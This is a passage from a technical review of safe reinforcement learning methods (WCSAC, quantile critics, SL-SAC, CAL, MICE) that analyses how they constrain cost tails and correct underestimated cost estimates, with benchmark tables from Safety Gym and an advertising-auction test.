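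The theorem that justifies training the actor on CVaR has a bigger problem, because its proof assumes that both the policy and the environment are deterministic. If rewards depend only on the state and action, every return is then certain, so the variance is zero and CVaR equals the mean. The proof therefore covers only problems without risk, which excludes the driving tests, where other cars yield, ignore the agent or accelerate at random. Neither method has been proved to reach the chosen CVaR in the setting it was built for, so the evidence for both is experimental.

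### The StaticEnv test

The main test of WCSAC used StaticEnv, a simplified Safety Gym task. A robot that can turn and drive forwards or backwards starts at a random position on a flat map and has to reach a goal. The goal and a single hazard stay in the same places in every episode. Each step inside the hazard costs 1, and every step incurs a time penalty of 0.2 in the reward. Yang and colleagues set the cost limit at 15 and trained every method for three million steps with three random seeds. They then ran each final policy 100 times per seed, giving 300 test runs per method, so the worst tenth is the 30 runs with the highest cost.

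| Method | Mean cost | Mean of worst half | Mean of worst tenth | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 32.5 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 | −0.43 |
| Random actions | 49.1 | 98.1 | 431.6 | −20.10 |

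In this test, SAC-Lagrangian met its limit on mean cost, but the worst 30 of its 300 runs accounted for 99% of the total cost. The other 270 had a mean cost of about 0.1. Plain SAC, which has no cost limit, drives straight through the hazard, so its mean cost was higher, but its worst runs had much lower costs than SAC-Lagrangian's.

WCSAC at α = 0.1 reduced the mean of the worst tenth to 14.3, just inside the limit. Its paths stayed well clear of the hazard, while those of SAC-Lagrangian, CPO and WCSAC at α = 0.9 crossed part of it. Its return was −0.43, compared with 0.27 for SAC-Lagrangian. That difference equals the time penalty for three or four extra steps and is small compared with the gap of 21 between SAC and random actions.

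The tail results depend on very few episodes. SAC-Lagrangian's 30 worst runs had a total cost of about 4,250. Five runs in which the robot spent most of its 1,000 steps stuck in the hazard would be enough to produce that total, and all five could come from one seed. WCSAC at α = 0.1 passed by a margin of 0.7, or about 20 unsafe steps over all 300 runs.

The α = 0.9 row is the hardest to explain. At that level the algorithm adds only a fifth of a standard deviation to the mean, so it should behave much like SAC-Lagrangian (α = 1), and Yang and colleagues found that it did during training. Yet in the final test its mean cost was 4.2, compared with 141.8 for SAC-Lagrangian and 14.3 at α = 0.1, and its return was higher than at α = 0.1. Differences between individual training runs seem a likelier cause of the large drop from SAC-Lagrangian than such a small change in the constraint. If so, only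 part of the drop from 141.8 to 14.3 is due to CVaR.

The WCSAC versions at α = 0.9 and 0.5 also stayed far below the cost limit of 15. Their constraints apply to the mean cost of the worst 90% and the worst 50% of runs, which was 4.6 and 3.6 respectively. Both versions were safe, but an algorithm that controlled risk accurately would have come closer to the limit and earned more reward. Later work on exploration treats this excessive caution as a fault to correct.

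Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment the following year with ten seeds, a cost limit of 8 and 1,000 test runs per method, which gives a clearer comparison. With the Gaussian critic at α = 1, the mean cost was 8.04, almost exactly on the limit, the worst half of runs averaged 13.4, and the return was 0.75. At α = 0.5, the worst half averaged 7.3, within the limit, and the return was 0.66. The CVaR constraint therefore nearly halved the cost of the worst half of runs, with a small loss of reward. The extreme tail of 2021 did not recur. With the worst half averaging 13.4, the worst tenth could average at most 67, even if the rest of that half cost nothing.

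StaticEnv is an easy task, with one hazard that never moves. Yang and colleagues also trained in DynamicEnv, where the goal and several hazards change position every episode. By the end of training, SAC-Lagrangian and all the WCSAC versions had a mean cost within the limit, but CPO did not. Lower values of α led to fewer violations during training. The Gaussian critic did worse in later tests on harder maps, partly because real cost distributions are often not bell-shaped.

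Even a small α can't prevent high costs in the first training episodes, because an untrained agent acts more or less at random, and random actions had a mean cost of 49.1, over three times the limit.

Other researchers have largely accepted the main result. According to *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023), WCSAC and a trust-region method with a CVaR constraint both exceeded limits less often than methods that constrain the mean.

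### Keeping every episode within the limit

CVaR does not bound the worst outcome, and the 2021 paper's plots show that some runs of WCSAC at α = 0.1 still went over the limit.

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) treats the true worst case, in which every trajectory has to stay within the limit, as a separate problem. Its method adds the cost accumulated so far to the state, so the agent's actions can depend on how much of its allowance is left, and subtracts a penalty from the reward once the total passes the limit. As the penalty grows without bound, the best policy never exceeds the limit, if such a policy exists. WCSAC's agent doesn't track this total, so it behaves the same way in a given position whether it has accumulated 14 of its 15 allowed units of cost or none.

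In StaticEnv with a cost limit of 8, the budget-tracking method performed about as well as WCSAC. In simulated highway driving and a puddle-avoidance task, its costs were similar to WCSAC's and its reward was higher. The comparison used WCSAC only at α = 0.9, so it provides little evidence about control of the tail of the cost distribution.

In the two-step problem, an agent that tracks its accumulated cost can move once and then stop, so every episode has a cost of 1 and a reward of 1. This reward is higher than the 0.62 from moving with probability 0.31 at each step, and only 0.095 lower than that of the best policy allowed by the CVaR constraint at α = 0.1.

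## Quantile critics for costs that are not bell-shaped, from 2022

WCSAC calculates CVaR from a mean and a variance, which works only if costs follow a bell curve. When Yang and colleagues extended the method for a journal article in 2022, they plotted the episode costs on two Safety Gym tasks, and neither plot was bell-shaped. So they added a second version of WCSAC, whose critic learns the cost distribution without assuming its shape.

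### Same mean and variance, different tail

Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the rest, so the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30. At α = 0.1, the bell-curve formula gives a CVaR of $10 + 1.755 \times 30$, or about 63, but the true CVaR is 100, because every episode in the worst tenth has a cost of 100. A learner with a limit of 70 would accept this policy even if its estimates of the mean and variance were perfect.

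The formula can also overestimate the risk. If a policy costs 0 or 20 with equal probability, the mean and the standard deviation are both 10, and the formula gives 27.6, which is more than any episode can cost. The learner would then give up reward for no gain in safety.

For a given mean and standard deviation, the highest possible CVaR is the mean plus $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$ standard deviations. At α = 0.1, that is 3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.755 for a bell curve. At α = 0.5, it is 1 standard deviation, compared with 0.8, so assuming a bell curve can underestimate CVaR by at most about 0.2 standard deviations.

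### Implicit quantile networks

The quantile of a cost distribution at level τ is the cost that a fraction τ of outcomes do not exceed. An implicit quantile network takes the state, the action and a level τ between 0 and 1, and outputs the corresponding quantile, $C_\tau(s,a)$. Dabney and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for agents that maximise a single reward, and Yang and colleagues applied it to a separate safety cost.

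Each update starts with a transition from the replay buffer and a next action $a'$ drawn from the current policy. The learner then draws two random sets of levels, $\tau_i$ for the estimates and $\tau'_j$ for the targets, and computes all the differences

$$\delta_{ij} = c + \gamma\, C_{\tau'_j}(s',a') - C_{\tau_i}(s,a).$$

It adjusts the network to reduce the quantile Huber loss of these differences,

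$$\rho_\tau(\delta) = \big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{\delta<0\}\big|\,\frac{L_\kappa(\delta)}{\kappa}, \qquad L_\kappa(\delta) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12\delta^2 & \text{if } |\delta| \le \kappa, \\ \kappa\big(|\delta| - \tfrac12\kappa\big) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\delta<0\}$ is 1 if the estimate is above the target and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.9, an estimate that is too low therefore gets a weight of 0.9, and one that is too high gets 0.1. Outside the quadratic zone, the size of each error's gradient depends only on its weight, so the gradients cancel when nine targets in ten lie below the estimate, which is then the 0.9 quantile.

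To get CVaR, the learner draws $K$ levels between $1-\alpha$ and 1 and averages the network's outputs:

$$\Gamma_\alpha(s,a) \approx \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^{K} C_{\tilde\tau_k}(s,a), \qquad \tilde\tau_k \sim U[1-\alpha,\,1].$$

For the policy whose cost is 100 in a tenth of episodes, the quantile at every level above 0.9 is 100, so the average is 100, which is the correct value. The actor and the multiplier λ then use $\Gamma_\alpha$ as before.

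Quantile regression also avoids the fault in the Gaussian critic's variance loss, which shrinks rare costs because it takes the square root of a target from a single transition. In quantile regression, each transition adds its own cost to the set of targets, so a rare cost keeps its full size.

The quadratic zone makes training smoother but biases the quantiles. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the size of the bias to future research. They set κ = 1, which is large compared with the discounted cost limits of 0.8 in StaticEnv and 2.5 in the harder tasks. Suppose the discounted cost is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so that all errors fall inside the quadratic zone. The estimate at level τ then settles at $0.1\tau/(0.9 - 0.8\tau)$ instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at τ = 0.9. The estimated CVaR is 0.70 instead of 1 at α = 0.1, and 0.33 instead of 0.20 at α = 0.5. The estimated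 mean is 0.18 instead of 0.10. The safety constraint is therefore too loose when applied to the extreme tail and too strict when applied to the average. The bias is smaller where costs vary by much more than κ.

### SpyGame

Yang and colleagues first compared the two critics in SpyGame, an invented problem in which a spy carries out up to 100 missions. On each mission the spy chooses a degree of risk $a$ between 0 and 1. The cost, representing traces left behind, is random between $0.5a$ and $1.5a$, and the average reward increases with $a$. In one variant every spy completes all 100 missions, so total costs form a single, nearly bell-shaped peak, and the cost limit is 25. In the other, spies retire after five missions unless their average reward exceeds 0.15. The low total costs of those who retire early form a second peak, and the limit is 15.

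After 30,000 training steps, Yang and colleagues ran each policy for 10,000 episodes. With α = 1, both versions of WCSAC ended close to the limit in both variants of the game. With α = 0.1, both versions kept the worst tenth of episodes within the limit in the one-peaked variant, and the quantile version came closer to the limit. This variant is an easy test, because with a constant $a$ the worst tenth of episodes have a cost only about 5% above the average.

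In the two-peaked game, the Gaussian version was safe for α of 0.7 or more but increasingly unsafe below that, and it broke the limit at α = 0.1. The quantile version was safe at every α, though it became more cautious than necessary as α fell.

A critic that learned too low a mean or variance is a likelier cause of the Gaussian version's failure than the shape of the distribution, which is Yang and colleagues' explanation. If the spies hold $a$ constant at 0.15, they reach the limit of 15 over 100 missions, and only about 2% of them retire early, so nearly all episodes are in the high-cost peak. The worst tenth of episodes have a mean cost of about 15.8, but the bell-curve formula, given the true mean and variance, returns about 18.6. Assuming a bell curve should therefore have made the spies too cautious.

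### PointGoal and CarButton

The harder tests were two Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 25. In PointGoal, a simple robot must reach a series of goals without entering hazards or hitting a vase. In CarButton, a car-like robot must press the correct button while avoiding hazards and moving objects. Yang and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds and tested each final policy 100 times.

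| Method | PointGoal: return | Mean cost | Worst half | CarButton: return | Mean cost | Worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 28.9 | 62.8 | 71.6 | 21.4 | 201.1 | 247.1 |
| CPO | 21.5 | 43.0 | 50.4 | 3.6 | 80.2 | 116.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 17.8 | 24.5 | 30.1 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 35.1 |
| Gaussian, α = 1 | 23.1 | 40.4 | 61.2 | 11.5 | 65.0 | 80.9 |
| Quantile, α = 1 | 15.5 | 23.4 | 28.7 | 1.4 | 24.0 | 32.3 |
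| Gaussian, α = 0.5 | 19.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 | 7.1 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 9.2 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 0.6 | 16.0 | 20.1 |

Only the quantile versions met their own constraints on both tasks. At α = 0.5, only the quantile version kept the worst half of runs within 25.

On PointGoal, that version earned about half the return of PPO-Lagrangian, although its mean cost was only 3.7 lower. The quantile version at α = 1 is a fairer comparison, since PPO-Lagrangian also constrains only the mean. It earned 15.5 against PPO-Lagrangian's 17.8, at nearly the same cost. The off-policy methods converged faster, but after 4.5 million steps they had no advantage in reward at equal cost on this task. On CarButton, every method that came close to the cost limit did so mainly by hardly doing the task, and earned almost nothing compared with SAC.

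On the easy StaticEnv task, the Gaussian version did better. At α = 0.5, its return was 0.66, compared with 0.40 for the quantile version, while the cost in the worst half of runs was about the same with either critic (7.3 and 7.2).

The worst-half figures look doubtful. On PointGoal, the Gaussian version at α = 0.5 had a reported mean cost of 37.2, and the worst half of its runs averaged 38.3, which implies that the better half averaged 36.1. Such similar costs are hard to believe when the hazards move every episode. Plain SAC's results on StaticEnv are odd in the same way. Its worst-half cost was twice its mean cost in the 2021 paper, but only 3% above the mean in the journal article. Averaging groups of runs before sorting them would explain the narrow spread, and would also hide much of the tail. The mean costs do not have this problem.

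### A multiplier that fell while the limit was broken

During training on PointGoal and CarButton, the Gaussian version's cost levelled off far above the limit. The multiplier λ quickly fell to a small value and stayed there, when it should have kept rising until the cost came down. Yang and colleagues conclude that the algorithm wrongly treated the policy as safe.

The size of the error can be estimated. At α = 1, the true mean cost on PointGoal was 40.4, or about 4.0 in discounted terms if the costs are spread evenly. For λ to fall, the critic's average estimate had to be below 2.5. With a small λ, the actor concentrated on reward, and no step in the algorithm compared the critic's estimate with the costs the robot actually incurred.

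The bell-curve assumption cannot be the cause. At α = 1, the Gaussian version is the same as SAC-Lagrangian and uses only the mean. At α = 0.5, it adds 0.8 standard deviations to the mean, so if the sum was below 2.5, the estimated mean was too. The true mean was about 3.7, so the critic underestimated the average cost even before the adjustment for the tail.

The quantile version kept the mean cost within the limit even at α = 1, where it doesn't measure the tail separately, so a better model of the tail can't fully explain its success. Yang and colleagues suggest that quantile regression improves exploration and prevents overfitting. The bias from the Huber loss may also have helped, because it raises the estimated mean when costs are rare. The experiments don't separate these explanations. Off-policy cost estimates also tend to be too low because the critic has limited data.

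*SafeTAC* (Kim, Heo and Oh, 2022) reduces the bias in cost estimates by using longer targets. An ordinary target adds one recorded cost to the critic's estimate of later costs. SafeTAC also includes the recorded costs of several later steps, giving less weight to steps that the current policy would be unlikely to take. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023) does something similar for quantile critics by combining targets of different lengths into one target distribution.

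### Trust regions with replayed data

Another response is to remove the multiplier. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* limits each policy update to a trust region, as CPO does, but constrains CVaR and learns from a replay buffer. The method is called off-policy TRC. To predict the cost of a changed policy $\pi'$, it starts from the current policy's cost and adds a correction from the buffer:

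$$J_c(\pi') \approx J_c(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}\,A_c(s,a)\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the behaviour policy that gathered the data. The first term comes from the latest 1,000 steps, so fresh experience anchors the prediction. A second formula of the same kind predicts the mean squared cost. Together they give a variance and, through the bell-curve formula, CVaR.

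The prediction gets worse as the policy moves away from the data in the buffer, so the permitted step shrinks. If $D$ is the KL divergence between the behaviour policy and the current one, the limit on the next step is

$$\delta + \frac D2 - \sqrt{D\left(\delta + \frac D4\right)} .$$

The experiments use δ = 0.001. With this value, a policy that matches the buffer can take the full step. The permitted step falls to 38% of the full step at $D = 0.001$ and to 8% at $D = 0.01$. The buffer for the simpler robots holds only 50,000 steps, so the method gives up much of the old data that SAC would reuse.

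In simulated running, walking and navigation, off-policy TRC had the fewest total violations during training. The tests of WCSAC's final policies do not measure violations during training. At α = 0.125, off-policy TRC had fewer violations than at α = 1 on three of the five tasks and about as many on the other two. A wheeled robot, the Jackal, trained in simulation and then drove through a real obstacle course for ten episodes without a violation.

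The same experiments included Gaussian WCSAC, which scored poorly on every task. On the Jackal and a four-legged robot, it learned to stand still. The paper attributes this to the multiplier λ, which can grow so large after early violations that the policy becomes far too cautious. In the journal tests on PointGoal, by contrast, λ was too small. Since off-policy TRC and Gaussian WCSAC both use the bell-curve formula, the gap between them has more to do with how they enforce the constraint than with the shape of the distribution. The score also divides reward by the number of violations plus one, which favours methods with very few violations.

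### Risk over whole episodes

A quantile critic can also use other weightings of the tail. CVaR gives equal weight to all outcomes in the worst fraction α and none to the rest. A spectral risk measure allows any weights that never decrease as outcomes get worse:

$$R_\sigma(C) = \int_0^1 F^{-1}(u)\,\sigma(u)\,du, \qquad \int_0^1 \sigma(u)\,du = 1 .$$

For example, with $\sigma(u) = 2u$, the weight rises linearly from zero for the best outcome to twice the average for the worst.

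In *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2024) point out that methods such as WCSAC only approximate the risk of an episode, by averaging the risks of separate states. More accurate quantile estimates don't fix this, because the average still leaves out the differences between starting positions.

Their solution uses another formula for the same quantity, which for CVaR is

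$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_b \left\{ b + \frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C-b)\big] \right\}.$$

For a fixed threshold $b$, the learner only has to limit an ordinary average, the expected excess over $b$. Predicting that excess requires the cost accumulated so far, so the method adds this total to the state. An outer search looks for the threshold that allows the most reward. Unlike WCSAC, this procedure has a convergence proof. Kim, Cho and colleagues showed that it converges to an optimum for problems small enough to store in a table, and they describe this result as the first such guarantee for reinforcement learning with risk constraints.

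*Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) adds a CVaR term to quantile-based Q-learning and proves that repeated updates converge to a unique cost distribution. The proof covers only the critic's estimates and does not guarantee that the policy stays within a cost limit. In simulation, a mobile robot reached its goal more often and had fewer collisions with this method than with risk-neutral methods.

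The budget-tracking method in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* also adds accumulated cost to the state, and one variant penalises only the excess over the limit $d$. This amounts to fixing the threshold $b$ at $d$. If the average excess is $x$, then by the formula above, CVaR is at most $d + x/\alpha$. At α = 0.1, an average excess of 0.5 allows a CVaR up to 5 above the limit. The user chooses the size of the penalty, but the resulting excess is known only after training. On a simulated task of merging into traffic, the method was marginally better than WCSAC in both reward and cost. That comparison used WCSAC's Gaussian critic and did not test the quantile version.

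### Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic

Keswani and colleagues address the falling multiplier most directly. Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic (SL-SAC) keeps a list $\mathcal W$ of recent episode costs and updates λ from those measurements:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\mathcal W] - d)\big).$$

Both terms are plain episode totals, so the comparison needs no discounting. On PointGoal, measured costs around 40 would have raised λ at every update, whatever the critic estimated. The actor still relies on a quantile critic to learn which actions lead to high costs, so a critic that ranks actions wrongly can do harm.

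"Langevin" refers to the random noise that SL-SAC adds when updating its three pairs of reward critics, to keep them from settling on the same poor solution. When Keswani and colleagues tried this noise on the cost critic, its estimates became unstable, so they train that critic in the usual way.

They tested SL-SAC on ten tasks from Safety-Gymnasium with a cost limit of 25, using five seeds and 30 test runs. SL-SAC and the quantile version of WCSAC both used α = 0.5. The table shows return and mean cost on four of the tasks. The first two limit a walking robot's speed, and the last two are navigation tasks.

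| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | Quantile WCSAC | SL-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 1,707 at cost 13.7 | 2,846 at cost 10.6 | 3,104 at cost 3.6 |
| Walker2d, speed limit | 2,582 at cost 28.2 | 2,705 at cost 29.1 | 3,004 at cost 5.1 |
| CarGoal | 11.9 at cost 17.3 | 10.3 at cost 6.8 | 22.2 at cost 10.1 |
| PointGoal | 15.0 at cost 20.0 | 5.5 at cost 3.2 | 11.0 at cost 16.9 |

Six of the seven tasks on which SL-SAC had the lowest cost were speed-limit tasks, and one of those was a tie with WCSAC at zero. On CarGoal and PointGoal, WCSAC's cost was lower, but SL-SAC earned twice the reward and stayed within the limit. SL-SAC's results are better there because the aim is to earn as much reward as the limit allows. By the same standard, SAC-Lagrangian did better than either on PointGoal, if only mean cost matters. The results include only mean costs, so they don't show whether SL-SAC or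 WCSAC met the constraint on the worst half of episodes.

Smaller values of α make the estimates less reliable. Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in a critic's CVaR is at most $\epsilon/\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\epsilon$ is the root-mean-square error over all quantile levels. This bound is $1.4\epsilon$ at α = 0.5, $3.2\epsilon$ at α = 0.1 and $10\epsilon$ at α = 0.01. Subtracting the bound from the limit would make the constraint safe against critic error, but calculating $\epsilon$ requires the true distribution. Keswani and colleagues leave the limit unchanged and argue that a low training loss indicates a small error. But the loss compares the critic with targets that contain its own estimates, so a critic that consistently underestimates the cost can also have a low loss.

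Rare events provide little data for any of these methods. An accident that happens in one episode out of 1,000 occurs only four or five times in the 4,500 episodes of a PointGoal training run. An update that draws 32 quantile levels, as in SL-SAC, has only a 28% chance of including one above 0.99. Measured costs have the same problem. The worst tenth of the last 100 episodes is just ten episodes, and the policy has changed since the agent collected them.

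## Why off-policy cost estimates run low, and how they are corrected, from 2024

The Gaussian version of WCSAC exceeded its cost limit on PointGoal because its critic underestimated the cost. Wu and colleagues explain why a critic's estimates, which could in principle be too high or too low, tend to be too low when the policy is trained to reduce cost.

### How the cheapest-looking action misleads

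Suppose a state has ten possible actions, each with a true future cost of 20. The critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. A policy that minimises cost picks the action with the lowest estimate, and the lowest of ten such estimates averages about 12.3. If the limit is 15, the policy appears to be within it, but its true cost will be 20 whichever action it picks. In 82% of such states, at least one of the ten estimates is below 15.

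The bias grows with the number of actions. With 100 actions, the lowest estimate averages 7.5. The bias is smaller where the true costs differ widely, because the action with the lowest estimate then usually does have a low cost. The actor in SAC-Lagrangian is also trained on reward, so it doesn't always choose the action with the lowest cost estimate. But a higher λ makes training push it more strongly towards actions with low estimates, so the bias tends to be largest when the cost limit matters most.

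Bootstrapping then spreads the error. The target for one step contains the critic's estimate for the next action, and the same policy chose that action. If each choice lowers the estimate by $b$ on average, and nothing corrects it, the total bias $B$ satisfies $B = \gamma(B + b)$, so

$$B = \frac{\gamma\, b}{1-\gamma} .$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is 99 times $b$. An underestimate of 0.01 per choice therefore lowers the discounted cost estimate by about 1, which is enough to make a policy with a cost of 34 per episode appear to have a cost of 24.

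New data eventually correct the error, because the agent takes the action whose cost it underestimated and records what happens. Replay slows the correction, because a random batch of 256 from a buffer of a million transitions includes any particular transition only about once in 3,900 updates. The errors also start out larger, since the actor may favour actions that are rare in the buffer.

Wu and colleagues measured the bias in SAC-Lagrangian's cost critic by pausing training at intervals, running the current policy for 100 episodes, and comparing its average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. On both tasks they show, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the policy exceeded the cost limit.

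Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, made the same comparison for CPO and an on-policy Lagrangian method, with 1,000 episodes per measurement, and found consistent underestimation even though both methods use fresh data. But those methods measure the overall level of cost from fresh episodes and use the critic only to predict how a change of policy would affect it. SAC-Lagrangian usually relies on the critic for both.

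A reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, but the Lagrange multiplier λ depends on the size of the cost estimate. In the extreme case described by Wu and colleagues, where the policy is fixed, the best λ is infinite if the estimated cost is above the limit and zero if it is below.

### An upper bound from several critics

SAC counters overestimated rewards by taking the lower of two critics' estimates, so the obvious remedy for underestimated costs is to take the higher of two. In the ten-action example, using two independent critics this way would raise the average estimate for the chosen action from 12.3 to 16.6. This exceeds the limit of 15, so λ would rise, but the estimate is still well below the true cost of 20. When Gao and colleagues tried this on two navigation tasks, it reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it. They attribute the remaining bias to correlation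 between the two networks, though in the example some bias remains even when the critics are independent.

Wu and colleagues use more critics and an explicit safety margin. Their method, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains $N$ cost critics and replaces the usual estimate with

$$Q_c^{\text{up}}(s,a) = m(s,a) + k\,\sigma(s,a),$$

where $m$ is the mean of the $N$ estimates, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $k$ sets the degree of caution. They use four critics for simulated running robots and six for Safety Gym, with $k = 0.5$ on all tasks but one. In the ten-action example, averaging four independent critics raises the chosen action's estimate to 16.2, and adding half a standard deviation brings it to about 18.

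The actor's loss and the update of λ use the upper bound $Q_c^{\text{up}}$, but the critics' targets do not. Each critic learns from its own earlier estimates, which don't include the margin, so the margin doesn't build up from step to step as the bias does.

CAL's margin accounts only for epistemic uncertainty, not for variation in cost between episodes as WCSAC's does. CAL therefore still constrains only the mean cost, and a policy with a few disastrous episodes can satisfy the constraint.

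The margin lowers the reward because it rules out some safe policies. In the earlier example with a fast and a slow route, the best mixture had a reward value of 8.5 at the discounted limit of 2.5, and lowering the limit by one unit also lowers the reward by one unit. If the critics' standard deviation is 0.4, then $k = 0.5$ lowers the effective limit to 2.3 and the reward to 8.3. At $k = 2$ they fall to 1.7 and 7.7. In CAL's tests, larger values of $k$ generally lowered the cost, but too large a value held back the reward. With $k = 0$ there were many more violations, and on two of the three tasks the policy never came to satisfy the limit.

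The margin also works only if the critics' errors differ. CAL's critics share an architecture and training data, and differ only in their starting weights. If the buffer contains no record of an obstacle approaching from behind, all six may extrapolate from the same harmless examples and estimate a cost near zero. The margin is then small because their estimates barely differ.

If each critic's error in the ten-action example still has a standard deviation of 5, but four fifths of the variance is common to all four critics, the upper bound for the chosen action averages about 13.8 instead of 18, and the limit of 15 again looks satisfied. Adding more critics hardly helps, because averaging removes only the part of the error that they don't share. Li and colleagues name a similar weakness as the main limitation of their ensemble. Its critics learn from pooled targets, which may make their estimates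 too alike for unfamiliar states and actions.

Sparse costs are another difficulty. On PointButton2, a navigation task where unsafe contacts are rare, CAL's bound did not exceed the true cost early in training, when a safety margin matters most.

### What the quadratic term does

The other half of CAL deals with oscillation. Let $g = \mathbb{E}[Q_c^{\text{up}}] - \bar d$ be the estimated excess over the discounted limit. The actor maximises

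$$\mathbb{E}[Q_r] - \lambda g - \frac{\nu}{2}\, g^2 \quad \text{if } \lambda + \nu g > 0,$$

and the reward alone otherwise. This is the augmented Lagrangian, a standard tool of constrained optimisation, and $\nu$ is a fixed positive number (Wu and colleagues call it $c$). In effect, it replaces λ in the actor's update with

$$\tilde\lambda = \max(0,\; \lambda + \nu g).$$

The quadratic term raises the penalty weight on cost as soon as the estimated cost exceeds the limit, without waiting for λ to accumulate. It also lowers the weight as soon as the estimate falls below the limit, even if λ is still high from earlier violations, which avoids needless caution. In the control-engineering terms of Stooke and colleagues, the quadratic term adds a proportional response to an integral controller.

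In the two-route example, an ordinary Lagrangian makes the objective linear in the share of trips that take the fast route. The best choice is therefore always to use one route for every trip, and the policy switched between the two indefinitely. The quadratic term makes the objective a curve with a peak, so the best policy can mix the routes. At $\lambda = 0.75$ and $\nu = 10$, it takes the fast route on 51% of trips, for a cost of 2.525 against the limit of 2.5. The effective multiplier $\tilde\lambda$ is then exactly 1, the value at which the two routes are equally attractive.

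The quadratic term makes the weight on cost respond faster to the cost estimate, including its errors. At $\nu = 10$, an estimate that is 0.1 too low immediately reduces the weight by 1, so the quadratic term could do harm without the upper bound.

Wu and colleagues prove that, near a locally optimal policy and with a large enough $\nu$, changes in the policy and λ steadily shrink. The proof treats training as a continuous process, not as a series of noisy updates. They expect this stability to help the critics too, because a policy that stays in one region collects data there. The critics' estimates should then move closer together, which shrinks the margin and raises the permitted cost towards the true limit. Their measurements fit this account, with the critics' disagreement falling towards zero during training and the upper bound approaching the true cost.

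With $\nu = 0$, CAL oscillated badly and did worse on both reward and cost. Very large values slowed the growth of reward because they penalized the policy too heavily for crossing the cautious boundary, even briefly. The best value also varies considerably between tasks. Wu and colleagues used 10 for most of them, 100 for the Ant robot and 1,000 for HalfCheetah and Humanoid.

### CAL's results in simulation and in an advertising auction

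The benchmark had five Safety Gym tasks and four running tasks in which the cost is the robot's speed, with six runs each. CAL trained for 100,000 to 500,000 steps. With so little data, it clearly outperformed three off-policy methods: WCSAC at α = 0.1, a version of SAC-Lagrangian with a more elaborate controller for λ, and CVPO, which first computes an improved policy that respects the limit and then fits the actor to it.

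Wu and colleagues gave five on-policy methods 5 million steps, 10 to 50 times as many as CAL. CAL's reward was comparable to the best of them on each task, although IPO earned more on several Safety Gym tasks. None of the five met the cost limit on every task. CAL had far fewer violations during training, and its training cost became steadier and moved closer to the limit.

CAL learns more from each interaction partly because it makes more updates, 20 per step on most tasks, whereas SAC usually makes one. Because this could make the comparison unfair, Wu and colleagues also tested the other off-policy methods with up to 20 updates per step on two tasks. Those methods then earned more reward but did not keep to the cost limit any better, as one would expect if more updates on a biased cost estimate only lead the policy to exploit its errors further.

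Li and colleagues had a different problem when they ran CAL with 20 updates per step. On tasks where each step costs either 0 or 1, it quickly became too cautious and lost reward, so they ran it with one update instead. They point out that the original running tasks had a richer cost signal, since speed gives a cost at every step. This difference can't fully explain the problem, because CAL also used 20 updates on Safety Gym, where costs are sparse.

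The most unusual test was on a commercial advertising platform, where the policy adjusted bids for 47,244 advertisers over four weeks. The aim was to maximise the advertisers' total spending while giving each at least a target return on that spending. The platform generated 51.2 million bidding records a week with a fixed policy, and the learner could update the policy only once a week, so a mistake in the cost estimate affected a whole week of bids. Wu and colleagues report the following results for the first and last weeks, in which CUP is an on-policy method and SAC-PID is the version of SAC-Lagrangian with the more elaborate controller.

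| Method | Week 1: payments | Targets missed | Week 4: payments | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 656 | 30.6% | 226 | 17.3% |
| CUP | 433 | 31.9% | 96 | 19.5% |
| CVPO | 374 | 31.7% | 51 | 20.5% |
| SAC-PID | 368 | 32.3% | 58 | 23.1% |
| WCSAC | 270 | 30.4% | 26 | 22.7% |

CAL brought in the highest payments every week and missed the fewest targets in the last two weeks. The payments are normalised to protect business data, and WCSAC's figure for week 3 is exactly 0 although it missed only 22.6% of targets that week. Zero on this scale therefore probably doesn't mean zero payments, so we can't conclude from the table that CAL more than doubled CUP's revenue in week 4. CAL's advantage over CUP on the constraint was smaller, about two percentage points, and CAL still missed about one target in six at the end.

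### MICE: remembering unsafe states

CAL adds a margin wherever its critics disagree, whether or not there is any danger nearby. Gao and colleagues instead raise the estimate near places where the agent has already incurred a cost. Their method is called memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation (MICE). It keeps a memory of unsafe states from the previous round of data collection and compares each new state $s$ with its ten nearest neighbours in that memory. The extra, "intrinsic" cost is

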